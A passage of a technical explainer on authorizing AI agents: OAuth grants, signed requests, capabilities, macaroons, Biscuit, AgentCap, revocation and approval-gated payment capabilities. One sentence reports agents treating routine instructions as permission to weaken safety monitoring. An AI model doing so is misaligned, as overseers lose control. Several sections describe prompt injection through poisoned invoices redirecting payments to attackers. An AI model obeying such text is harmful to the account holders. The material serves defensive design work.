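  "resource": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "auth_time": 1796115900,
  "acr": "aal2"
}
```

The payment interface accepts only tokens from the bank's own authorization server, so it does not need to trust the company's login service. The bank can use the optional login time and assurance level to apply its own rule about recent logins.

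Alice sees no consent screen at the bank. In an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications, she would approve the access herself, and her employer's login service would have no record of the connection. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, a September post about support for the grant in an identity server, presents central approval as a way to stop people approving requests without reading them. Central approval also lets the company see which applications are connected, but it gives the bank no evidence that Alice asked for this payment. The grant can include structured details such as the payee and amount, but the accounting system supplies them.

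The agent may be missing too. The `client_id` identifies the accounting system to the bank but doesn't identify run 93 of the payment agent. The draft allows an `act` claim for the actor, but version 04 doesn't define how a login service should process an actor token or whether the grant must then name the actor. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft, yet the bank's log might name the agent for only one of them.

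The bank must also limit which users each login service can sign grants for. Parecki and colleagues recommend including the user's email address or the bank's own identifier for the user in the grant, to help the bank find the right record. If the bank matched on email alone, another customer's login service could sign a grant for `alice@company.example` and gain access to her account. It is safer for the bank to look up users by issuer and subject together, and to accept grants from each login service only for that customer's staff. Even then, an attacker who controls the company's login service can sign a grant for any employee.

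### A platform vouches for its agent

Suppose the company builds the nightly run on an outside agent platform to collect new invoices from a supplier's billing portal. The run has no login to pass on. Staff can create agents on the platform whenever they start a project, but they usually have no authority to issue credentials at the portal. Companies then end up sharing one credential among all their agents, as Carleton wrote in August in the first version of the Workload Authorization Grant.

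Version 02, dated 2 November 2026, is an individual draft that no working group has adopted. Carleton, of Anthropic, wrote it with four others from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity. An administrator configures the portal's authorization server once to trust the platform's identity provider. The platform then signs a grant for each agent, and the server doesn't reject an agent merely because it is new.

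The August version sets out the claims in detail. At midnight the run might present this to the portal's authorization server:

```
{
  "iss": "https://company.agents.platform.example",
  "sub": "wimse://company.agents.platform.example/agent/c20b71",
  "aud": ["https://auth.portal.example",
          "https://auth.portal.example/token"],
  "iat": 1796169600,
  "exp": 1796169900,
  "jti": "44d9ae...",
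  "name": "Nightly invoice run",
  "groups": ["accounts"]
}
```

The portal decides what the agent may do by applying its own rules to the last line, for example that agents in the `accounts` group may read invoices. The name is only for display. The portal can log or block this particular agent by its subject, which stays the same if somebody renames the agent.

The August version requires a separate issuer for each customer of the platform. If customers shared an issuer, every service would have to check some other claim to tell them apart, and a service without that check would let one customer's agents into another's account.

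The portal places a lot of trust in the platform, which could sign a grant for an agent that doesn't exist. It also depends on how the company manages the platform, because anyone who can add an agent to the `accounts` group can in effect give it access to the invoices. The August grant is also a bearer token. In the simplest deployment the client doesn't authenticate, so a thief who copies the grant could exchange it before it expires. Carleton listed proof of key possession as an open issue.

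When the company deletes an agent, the platform stops signing grants for it, but the portal receives no notice of the deletion. If grants last five minutes and access tokens last one hour, the deleted agent could keep reading invoices for up to 65 minutes.

Version 02 describes itself as exploratory and not as a shipped design, but companies already use the mechanism. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic supports it in public beta for Claude Tag, where administrators choose which Slack channels can connect to a service, and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic says Datadog's and PostHog's MCP servers accept the grants. CVS Health uses them to connect agents to its internal MCP servers without an administrator configuring each agent.

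The draft excludes agents acting for a user. If Alice asks the same agent for an invoice during the day, the request identifies the agent to the portal but doesn't show that it is acting for her. The Identity Assertion grant always names the user but may leave out the agent. The acting subject includes both the user and the agent. Carleton intended the Workload Authorization Grant to work with delegation mechanisms that name the agent as the actor, but the August version left that combination to future documents.

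### Signed requests from unknown agents

Neither grant helps a website that has no prior relationship with the company or its platform. Suppose the invoice agent looks up a price list on a supplier's public site, where it has no account. The site could check the `User-Agent` header, which gives the program's name, but any program can copy another's name. Network addresses are little better, because unrelated customers of a cloud provider may share them.

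HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF standardised in 2024 as RFC 9421, let a sender sign chosen parts of a web request. An IETF group called Web Bot Auth has taken up the idea for crawlers and agents. Under the 2025 drafts that it started from, the request might look like this, with long values shortened:

```
GET /price-list HTTP/1.1
Host: www.supplier.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.platform.example"
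Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796121600;expires=1796121660;
    keyid="k3Vw...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zt8q...:
```

The site downloads the operator's public keys from a fixed location on the domain in `Signature-Agent`, selects the key that matches `keyid`, and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, someone holding the private key for a public key published on `agents.platform.example` signed a request to this site within the stated minute. The site can then admit operators it knows, limit how often they call, and send complaints to the responsible operator.

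A valid signature is evidence about a domain, but it doesn't identify the user or the run, and an attacker can register a new domain and send valid signatures from it. The signature in this example covers only the site's host name and the operator's address. Until it expired, someone who captured it could attach it to a request for another page on the same site, unless the site required a single-use value.

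*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft at version 03, uses the same standard to tie OAuth access tokens to a client's key. The OAuth group's meeting on 14 September focused on this proposal, according to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026). The proposal would help a service recognise a client that already has a token, but the visitor to the price list has none.

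### Agents that log in as their owners

A missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is human. Suppose Alice asks an agent in her browser to change her electricity tariff, and it logs in with her saved password. The electricity company sees the right password, her usual computer and a cookie from her last visit, which are the signs it would use to recognise Alice herself.

The company could look for unnaturally fast typing or straight mouse movements, though an agent can slow down to avoid detection. A strict filter would also lock out some people who use password managers or assistive software, because their activity can look automated. Operators also have a reason not to sign requests if websites use the signatures to block agents.

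A website might instead refuse passwords from agents and offer them delegation tokens. Reece points out that the website would then need a way to distinguish the agent's requests from the person's, which is the original problem. A valid delegation token is also not enough if the agent has Alice's password. The token shows what she delegated, but the agent could have acted through her account without using it. Reece therefore assumes in the draft that the agent has no other route to the resource, and leaves whoever builds the agent's environment to ensure this.

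Asking Alice to touch a security key before a payment would at least show that a person was present, though the agent might still have composed the request.

### The case for combining existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues based AIMS on existing standards "rather than defining new protocols". The best argument for this approach is that it makes AIMS easier to adopt. A billing portal that already runs OAuth could accept the August version of the Workload Authorization Grant by changing only its token endpoint. The format of its access tokens and the programs that check them would stay the same.

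Existing standards can also be extended to cover clients that nobody has registered. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a working-group draft at version 03 from 2 November, lets a client use a web address as its identifier. The authorization server fetches a description of the client from that address, so an agent can contact a server where it is not registered.

Somebody still has to establish trust beforehand. The Identity Assertion grant requires a login service that both sides already use, and the Workload Authorization Grant requires an administrator to approve the platform. Reece argues that such arrangements don't extend to an open network where agents from many organisations meet without preparation. If each of 1,000 companies dealt with each of 1,000 suppliers, their administrators might have to maintain a million trust entries. The portal can use a web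 address to find a client's description, but not to determine whether to show that client any invoices.

This objection matters little for Alice's payment. The bank and her employer had a contract long before the first agent, and one more entry in the bank's configuration adds little to it. The objection matters more for an agent that searches for new suppliers.

### Two proposals called AAuth

Flanagan (2026) notes with some exasperation in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two groups have independently written proposals called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version is a separate protocol and is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The version by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth.

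In Hardt's design, an agent provider issues the agent a token for the agent's own identity, and the agent signs its requests. A service can decide based on that identity alone, or rely on a *Person Server* that makes statements on the user's behalf. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) compares this design with OAuth and several others. It is a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, dated 17 November.

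AAuth is attractive because an agent keeps the same identity across services. OAuth has traditionally expected a client to register with each authorization server, but an agent may discover a service only halfway through a task. Supporters of OAuth can answer that identifiers based on web addresses already remove much of that registration. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, further delegation in AAuth also goes through the Person Server, so an outage there would block new handoffs much as an OAuth server outage does. Services would have to adopt a new protocol and would still depend on a central server.

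Rosenberg and White address a narrower problem. They wrote the first version of their draft, in 2025, for people who reach an agent by telephone or text message and have no browser in which to complete an OAuth login. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and uses them to request access. A model's mistake is dangerous here because an invented detail could match another customer, and the draft tries to prevent this. These callers do need a way to authorize an agent, but having the agent collect a caller's date of birth doesn't make it better proof of identity. The authorization server still needs to confirm the request with the account holder through another channel.

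### Decentralised identifiers and rules that travel

A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is an identifier that its owner can create without a central registry. Software can use it to look up or derive the owner's public key. Some delegation schemes use DIDs to let each party sign the next handoff itself. The invoice agent would use its key to sign a permission for the payment agent's key, and the bank would check the signatures back to Alice or her employer.

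Zagidulin and Caballero make the strongest practical case for this. The invoice agent can extend the chain without a server, unlike a client that relies on token exchange, so it can delegate work during an outage or create a sub-agent that exists for ten seconds.

Their own comparison shows that this advantage is limited, because a service can also verify OAuth's signed access tokens locally once it has the server's public keys. In every design they examined, revocation depends on reaching some server or shared record, so a bank that works entirely offline may accept a permission that Alice's employer has already withdrawn. DIDs solve acquisition but not binding. A valid chain shows that one key delegated to another, but the bank still has to know that the first key belongs to its customer.

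Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, wants a new standard for a different reason, so that an agent carries the limits on its authority in a form that every recipient interprets the same way. For example, an employer might let an agent place orders of up to 2,000 dollars each and 50,000 dollars a week in total. OAuth's richer formats can carry such limits, but Madhira argues that they don't define how independent companies should evaluate the limits. This criticism is fair, and a common rule language would help suppliers apply the limit on a single order. It wouldn't be enough to enforce the weekly limit, though. If the agent orders from thirty suppliers, none of them can see the total, so somebody has to keep a shared count.

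The problem of first contact between organisations that don't know each other also remains. Reece observes that they need not repeat the initial checks when a key changes, because an organisation can use its old key to sign its new one, and that the amount of checking can depend on the stakes. A supplier might show its price list to any agent with a valid signature, but it would want to establish which company would owe the money before shipping goods on credit.

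## Short-lived capabilities: narrowing, expiry and revocation

A token with the scope `payments:create` would let the payment agent pay any account any number of times until 10:50. A permission that covers only invoice 4471 would be much less useful to a thief, and a misled model could do less damage with it.

### Capabilities, roles and access lists

A capability combines the name of a resource and the permission to use it in one unforgeable token. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT designed a hypothetical supervisor program for computers that run several jobs at once. Each job had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the job could do with it, such as read it but not execute it. A program used a capability by giving its position in the list, and could change the list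 only through the supervisor. On a network, a service such as a bank can't control what its customers' programs keep in memory, so cryptography has to prevent forgery instead.

Other kinds of permission separate naming a resource from being allowed to use it. A *role*, such as "accounts clerk", belongs to a person and covers whatever the company lets clerks do. An entry in an *access control list* belongs to the resource, such as a bank's record that Alice may pay from the company's account. In both cases the request names an account, and the bank looks for a rule that allows the sender to make that request. An ordinary access token with the scope `payments:create` carries permission, but the agent fills in the payee and amount later. If the authorization server writes the invoice, payee and amount into the token, the token is a capability.

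Traditional capability systems ignore identity by design, as Zagidulin and Caballero note. A service accepts a valid capability no matter who presents it. This is a poor fit for agents because the bank has to log who acted. The capability for invoice 4471 should therefore also name Alice and the payment agent, and work only with the agent's key.

### Hardy's compiler and the payout account

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy (1988) describes it in *The Confused Deputy*. Users ran a compiler from a directory called SYSX and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to `(SYSX)STAT`, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`.

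One user gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the debugging file. The compiler had its licence, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no rule that works. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to SYSX. A check for `BILL` would miss other sensitive files. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using for each file. The staff added a system call to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

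In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. Users can't supply just a file's name and rely on the compiler's permission to write to it.

An agent that pays invoices is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier's invoice can contain any account number, and hidden text can induce the model to pay that account. The supplier has no authority over the company's money, but the agent does, and the bank checks the agent's authority.

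Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this weakness in the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In a test with a mocked payment system, a fixed model output contained a call to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain's default code made the change.

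Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, denied the same call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had approved. It also denied all 48 prepared attempts to get around its checks and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, in which an amount of "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic, got past the spending ceiling.

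An approved list is a big improvement, but it doesn't tie each payment to a particular request. If the hidden text names another supplier on the list, the payment still passes the account check. A capability for invoice 4471 would allow payment only to that invoice's supplier, provided the company took the account number from its supplier register. If the number came from a poisoned invoice, the capability would authorize payment to the attacker. A model with capabilities for several invoices could still use the wrong one.

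### Narrowing a macaroon twice

*Attenuation* means passing on a permission that can be narrower than the original but never wider. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token relies on an *HMAC*, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can feasibly compute the value for a new message without the key, or recover the key from the value.

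Suppose the bank issues the company a macaroon for payments from its account. The bank picks a secret root key K and an identifier that lets it find K again. The first signature, s0, is the HMAC of the identifier under K. The accounting system then adds a restriction, called a *caveat*, and signs it with s0 as the key. The invoice agent adds another before the handoff to the payment agent:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "m-7f31")
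s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = supplier-208, amount <= 1840.00 EUR")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 2026-12-01T10:50Z")
```

The payment agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s2, but not s0 or s1. When the agent sends the payment request, the bank looks up K, recomputes the three signatures in order and compares the last one with the signature it received. The bank then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

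To remove the time limit, the payment agent would have to present s1, which it can't derive from s2. To raise the amount, it would have to sign a different first caveat, which requires s0. It can add a caveat that allows 8,140 euros, but the original limit still applies because every caveat has to hold. For the same reason, if a macaroon contains several expiry times, the earliest one applies, as Madden (2024) notes in a presentation on macaroons and OAuth.

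The bank evaluates each caveat against the request, so nobody has to list the possible restrictions in advance, as they would under Hassan's profile. But the bank must refuse the request if it doesn't recognise a caveat.

A caveat can also require evidence from a third party. For example, the accounting system could require a fresh statement from the company's login service that Alice is still logged in. The login service would issue the statement as a second macaroon that lasts for seconds, and the payment agent would send both macaroons to the bank. The bank needs no prior relationship with the login service, because the caveat contains an encrypted key that the bank can recover and use to check the statement.

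HMACs are also fast. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. But only the bank can verify its macaroons. Verification requires K, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with no restrictions, so the bank can't give K to an auditor.

### Public-key signatures in Biscuit

Biscuit, a token format inspired by macaroons, uses public-key signatures instead. A token is a series of blocks, and each signature covers the content of its block and the public key for the next one:

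```
block 0:   pay from company account, pk1             signed with sk_root
block 1:   payee = supplier-208,
           amount <= 1840.00 EUR, pk2                signed with sk1
block 2:   time < 2026-12-01T10:50Z, pk3             signed with sk2
attached:  sk3
```

The holder can use the attached private key to sign one more block. The invoice agent received the token with sk2 attached. It generated the pair pk3 and sk3, signed block 2 with sk2, and replaced the attached sk2 with sk3. Under the Biscuit specification, holders are to destroy these temporary private keys right after using them. If the payment agent removes block 2, the remaining token is valid only with sk2, which the payment agent never had.

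Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole token, so an auditor could later check exactly what the bank accepted. A holder can also *seal* a Biscuit, which replaces the attached key with a final signature and prevents further narrowing, but not sharing. Zagidulin and Caballero think banning further delegation is generally a mistake, because a holder can always share its key or relay another agent's requests, and a ban just hides this. If the payment agent shared a sealed token, it would have to share the full permission because it couldn't narrow the token first.

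Neither format has as much support as OAuth. Madden gives the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an agent identity protocol built on Biscuit, says that Biscuit gets more right than the other existing options. But it adds that Biscuit is only a token format, and that two deployments that adopt it independently cannot interoperate.

### AgentCap

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply capabilities to every tool call an agent makes. The model proposes a call, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to sign a capability for it. A separate gateway verifies the capability before forwarding the call to the tool. With the limits from the sample banking policy in the paper, the token for Alice's payment might contain:

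```
j   token identifier              cap-5521
u   agent                         payment-agent/run-93
a   action                        write
r   resource                      bank_account/transfers
i   declared intent               pay_bill
s   session                       s-4402
θ   trust score at issuance       0.80
q   issued at                     10:42:05
e   expires at                    10:42:35
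b   call budget                   1
P   prerequisites                 get_balance
G   restricted groups             financial_write
ρ   audit record                  rec-90417
```

The declared intent only limits the token to one of the purposes the policy allows. It is not evidence of good behaviour, because the model supplies it. The prerequisites are capabilities the agent must already hold in the same session. The restricted groups prevent the agent from holding dangerous combinations of capabilities, as the forbidden pairs in Muruaga's envelope do.

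An agent can delegate a capability if the policy permits it. With d for the number of further handoffs allowed, a child token (marked with a prime) must satisfy five conditions:

```
action:        a' = a
resource:      r' = r
call budget:   b' ≤ b
expiry:        e' ≤ e
depth:         d' < d
```

The depth has to fall at every handoff, so no chain can continue forever. The gateway checks each link from the last token back to the first and rejects the chain if the company has revoked any token in it.

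A child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, so it can allow fewer calls or expire sooner, but it can't cover a smaller part of the resource. The invoice agent could use a macaroon to restrict a transfer permission to a single supplier, but it couldn't do this with a child token. The budget condition also compares each child only with its own parent. A parent with one call left could give one call to each of two children without violating the condition, so the gateway would have to keep a shared count to hold the total at one.

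The token doesn't name the payee either. The policy engine checks the payee before it issues the token, by tracking the source of each protected value. It rejects an account number that appears only in untrusted text, such as a note in a transaction record, but accepts one that also appears in Alice's own request. This check is meant to stop attacks like the misdirected payment.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the full AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, with 949 and 1,054 attacks respectively:

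| Benchmark and model | Attack success: without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o were meant only to produce a misleading text reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a field that it didn't label as untrusted.

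The zeros are less conclusive than they look because each condition had a single run and the researchers wrote the policies themselves for the benchmarks' tools. They did finalize the policies before testing and included no rules against particular attack texts. But a real attacker could look for a field that someone forgot to label, and Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which could cause trouble. By default, the score starts at 0.8. A refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8. After one refusal for an innocent mistake, a payment agent that started at 0.8 would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay again.

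### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a thief copies a token with lifetime L at a random moment before it expires. The time t since it was issued is equally likely to be anything from 0 to L, so the expected time left is

```
(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2
```

The table shows how many calls a thief could make in that time. The rates come from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), which takes one call per second as typical of a person and 100 per second as an example of a fast agent.

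| Credential | Average time left | Calls at 1 per second | Calls at 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 45 days | 3,888,000 | 388,800,000 |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 150 | 15,000 |

Replacing the 90-day key with a five-minute token shortens the exposure by a factor of 25,920. But a fast agent can still make 30,000 calls in five minutes, and a single payment call may be enough to do harm.

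The moment of theft is often not random. Malware on the agent's machine can copy each token as it arrives and use it for its full lifetime. If someone finds last week's log, a five-minute token in it will have expired, but a 90-day key may well still work. If the thief also steals whatever the agent uses to obtain new tokens, the lifetime of each token no longer limits the damage.

### Call budgets and single use

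A *call budget* limits how many times a credential can be used rather than how long it lasts. If a credential allows n calls before renewal and the agent has made k of them when the company revokes the agent's permission, the agent can make at most n − k more calls, however fast it is. Renewing once every n calls adds an overhead of 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10.

Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per time step and lost its permission at the start. The number of unauthorized calls depended on how the agent was cut off:

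- 6,000 when the credential expired after 60 steps;
- 2,400 when the agent checked its permission every 23 steps;
- 500 when a revocation notice took 5 steps to arrive;
- 50 with a budget of 50 calls.

These results follow from the inputs, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't test how a real system behaves. Budgets had no such advantage in another scenario, which had ten slower agents and a three-level delegation chain. There, a budget of 60 allowed 32.3 unauthorized calls on average, compared with 29.9 for expiry and 14.9 for revocation notices.

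Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials. A limit on the number of calls seems a poor replacement on its own, because an unused token could still work a year later. A call limit also needs a counter that the agent can't reset. If ten bank servers count separately, a thief can use the full limit at each of them. If they share a count, every call depends on a shared database, which could just as easily store revocations. AgentCap's sample payment rule uses both kinds of limit, allowing one call within 30 seconds.

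A budget of one makes the capability *single-use*. The bank can enforce this as it does for DPoP proofs, by keeping a list of the identifiers it has already accepted. Single use makes retries harder. If the bank pays but its reply gets lost, the payment agent tries again and gets a refusal that doesn't reveal whether the payment went through. If the agent then obtains a new capability, it may pay the supplier twice. The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same across all attempts at one payment. When the bank receives the same label again, it returns the original result instead of paying again.

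Parakhin points out that an attacker can use the calls left in a budget for whatever does the most harm, and that revoking a credential doesn't erase what the agent has already read.

### Revocation lists and shared signals

Suppose the company discovers at 10:43 that an attacker controls the payment agent, whose token is valid until 10:50. If the bank only verifies tokens locally, it will keep accepting this one until 10:50, even if the company revokes it. The bank could ask the authorization server about every token it receives, which OAuth calls *introspection*, but that adds a network call to each payment. It could instead download a *revocation list* of withdrawn token identifiers once a minute, but a revoked token could then still work for up to a minute. The list stays short if tokens expire quickly, because the bank can remove each identifier once its token expires.

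An *epoch counter* lets the company revoke many tokens at once. The company assigns each agent a number and puts it in the agent's tokens. The company can revoke all of the payment agent's tokens by raising that agent's number from 17 to 18 and telling the bank, which then rejects any token that contains 17.

The bank also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. KYA-OS, one of the designs that Zagidulin and Caballero compare, treats an unreachable list as a revocation. That is safer for payments, but an attacker who can block access to the list can stop every payment.

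Whoever notices a problem may not be the one who issued the token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how services can send each other signed notices about security events, such as the end of a user's session. If the company's login service sent such a notice at 10:43, the bank could block the agent without waiting for the token to expire. The notice would have to identify the agent separately from Alice, or the bank might block both. Global Token Revocation, an individual draft (version 06, February 2026), would let a login service ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. Revoking them all is appropriate if somebody steals Alice's laptop, but too broad if one agent is compromised.

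### Revoking a chain

After a handoff, the company may also need *cascading revocation*, which withdraws a permission and those derived from it. OAuth's token exchange doesn't require it. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a simple cascade can stop too many agents or too few.

The invoice agent and the treasury agent might both delegate work to the payment agent. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation, the payment agent should still be able to work for the treasury agent, but a cascade that stops everything downstream would stop it from working for either. If the payment agent has also delegated to an agent at another company, a cascade limited to the first company's own records would miss that agent.

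Liu and colleagues represent delegations as arrows in a graph G that starts from trusted roots. Let reach(G) be the set of agents with a path from a root. When the company withdraws the delegation e, it should stop

```
T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

Withdrawing a delegation e should stop the agents whose every path to a root included e. When several delegations are withdrawn together, the software must remove all of them from the graph before checking which agents still have a path. If the company withdraws both delegations to the payment agent and the software tests each one separately against the original graph, it finds another valid path both times and stops no agents.

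Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Agents with more than one delegator appeared in 13 of the 25. In all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have stopped a shared agent that still had authority, the rule kept the agent running. The sample is too small and selective to show how common sharing is. The problem also shrinks if the company revokes capabilities instead of agents. In AgentCap, each delegated token has one parent, so the company could revoke the tokens that came from the invoice agent without affecting those from the treasury agent.

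Child credentials can instead stop working by default. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme of heartbeat-bound credentials, in which sub-agents lose their authority unless their parent regularly proves that it is still running. This handles sub-agents whose parent has crashed, but it doesn't help while an attacker controls the parent, since the parent can keep sending the proofs.

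Even a complete cascade can miss work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that puts a message in a queue. The company then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a remote worker can still act on the message because nothing checks the token again. At the bank, the message might be a payment accepted at 10:42 and scheduled for 11:00.

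Zhu and Wang propose recording whose authority each queued operation depends on and adding a *fence*, a check at the point where the service commits to the operation. In their tests, three runs that relied only on cancellation or on revocation at the issuer let the late operation through. Two runs with fences blocked it, as did a restart and a run with an outdated process. If a service can't confirm that it has stopped the work, the protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate, even after a timeout. The protocol can't recover money the bank has already sent.

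### Whether expiry can replace revocation

If tokens last five minutes, the company can withdraw a permission by refusing to renew it. The bank needs no revocation list, because the token expires even if no notice arrives. Biscuit's documentation lists revocation as a non-goal because revocation requires records outside the token.

Expiry has this effect only if the authorization server checks the permission again at each renewal. If the server renews tokens for anyone with a valid refresh token, a thief who has one can keep getting new tokens until somebody revokes it. A system that uses short-lived tokens therefore still needs a way to revoke the longer-lived things they depend on, such as refresh tokens, workload registrations and Alice's delegation.

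Frequent renewal also adds load. An agent that runs all day needs 24 one-hour tokens or 288 five-minute tokens. For a thousand copies of the payment agent, five-minute tokens require about 3.3 renewals a second, and 30-second tokens about 33. Cryptography accounts for little of this load, since AgentCap took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token.

Outages are more serious. If the authorization server is down for ten minutes and agents renew only when their tokens expire, about a sixth of agents with one-hour tokens lose access before it recovers, while all agents with five-minute tokens lose access within the first five minutes. Renewing early would protect the agents with one-hour tokens, but a five-minute token will expire during a ten-minute outage no matter when it was renewed.

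Revocation adds little protection to Alice's payment, because the capability lasts only minutes and works once, and the bank will usually have processed the payment before anyone notices a theft. An agent that reconciles invoices all day needs access for longer. It could read the invoices with a one-hour token, to limit renewals, and obtain a separate single-use capability for each payment.

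## Permissions issued after an approved handoff

A single-use capability limits the damage from theft, but the authorization server still has to decide whether to issue it. If the server grants every request from the payment agent, a poisoned invoice can lead the agent to obtain a valid capability to pay the attacker.

Under *approval-gated issuance*, the agent starts with an identity but no permission to pay anyone. It requests the permission it needs, and the server issues a capability only after a person or a policy approves the request. The approval is a record that software can check, so nobody has to infer it from a conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Alice's instruction to pay the bill also leaves details unspecified, such as which account should receive the money and which agent may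 send it.

### From request to capability

For invoice 4471, the process might run as follows:

1. At 10:41:40 the invoice agent hands the task to the payment agent, which can prove its identity but has no token for payments.
2. The payment agent authenticates to the company's authorization server and sends a structured request.
3. The server checks the account number against the supplier register and finds that company policy requires Alice's approval.
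4. The server sends the details to Alice's phone. Ordinary software fills in the screen from the fields of the request, with no text written by a model.
5. Alice compares the details with what she wanted and approves with her fingerprint. The server stores the approval with a hash of the request.
6. At 10:42:05 the server issues a capability for this payment, which expires 30 seconds later.
7. At 10:42:07 the payment agent presents the capability. The bank checks that the payment matches it, pays, and marks the capability as used.

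The request in step 2 might contain:

```
{
  "principal": "alice",
  "recipient": { "agent": "payment-agent", "jkt": "Qm7x..." },
  "authorization_details": [ {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1840.00" },
    "creditorName": "Supplier 208",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE47...2093" },
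    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4471"
  } ]
}
```

The first two fields are made up for this example, and the third uses a standard OAuth format. The server copies the hash of the payment agent's key (`jkt`) into the capability, so the invoice agent can't use the capability.

Until step 6, the payment agent holds no permission that an attacker could steal. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests in its name, so the outcome depends on which requests Alice approves.

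### When the details change after approval

If the server recorded only that Alice approved "a payment", the agent could show her one payment and make another. The server therefore computes a hash of the request *r* that she saw:

```
h = SHA-256(canonical(r))
```

Before issuing the capability, the server recomputes the hash from the details it is about to sign, and refuses if it differs from the earlier hash. The `canonical` step is necessary because two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order, which would change the hash. RFC 8785 defines a fixed form that removes these differences, but it doesn't alter text values, so "1840.00" and "1840.0" still produce different hashes. This mismatch is safe because it would make the server refuse a good payment, not allow a bad one.

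If hidden text leads the model to change the amount to 8,140 euros after Alice approves, the hashes no longer match and the server refuses to issue the capability. If the server has already issued it, the bank rejects the payment because it doesn't match the capability.

A legitimate change has the same result. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice for 1,790 euros, Alice has to approve again. The company could avoid this by having her approve an upper limit of 1,840 euros, which the server would then enforce. That would allow for a discount, but it would also let a misled agent pay a wrong amount below the limit.

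The choice of fields matters as much as the hash. Suppose the request contained only the name "Supplier 208", and the bank's software looked up the account when it made the payment. An attacker who changed the account number in the supplier register to their own at 10:42:06 would receive the money, although nothing in the approved request had changed. The request and Alice's screen should therefore both include the account number.

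### Rich Authorization Requests

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9396, defines the `authorization_details` format. The format is for requests that a scope such as `payments:create` can't express, like a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Each object has a `type` that determines which other fields it may contain. The authorization server must reject any request with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field, so an agent can't add an instruction that the server doesn't understand.

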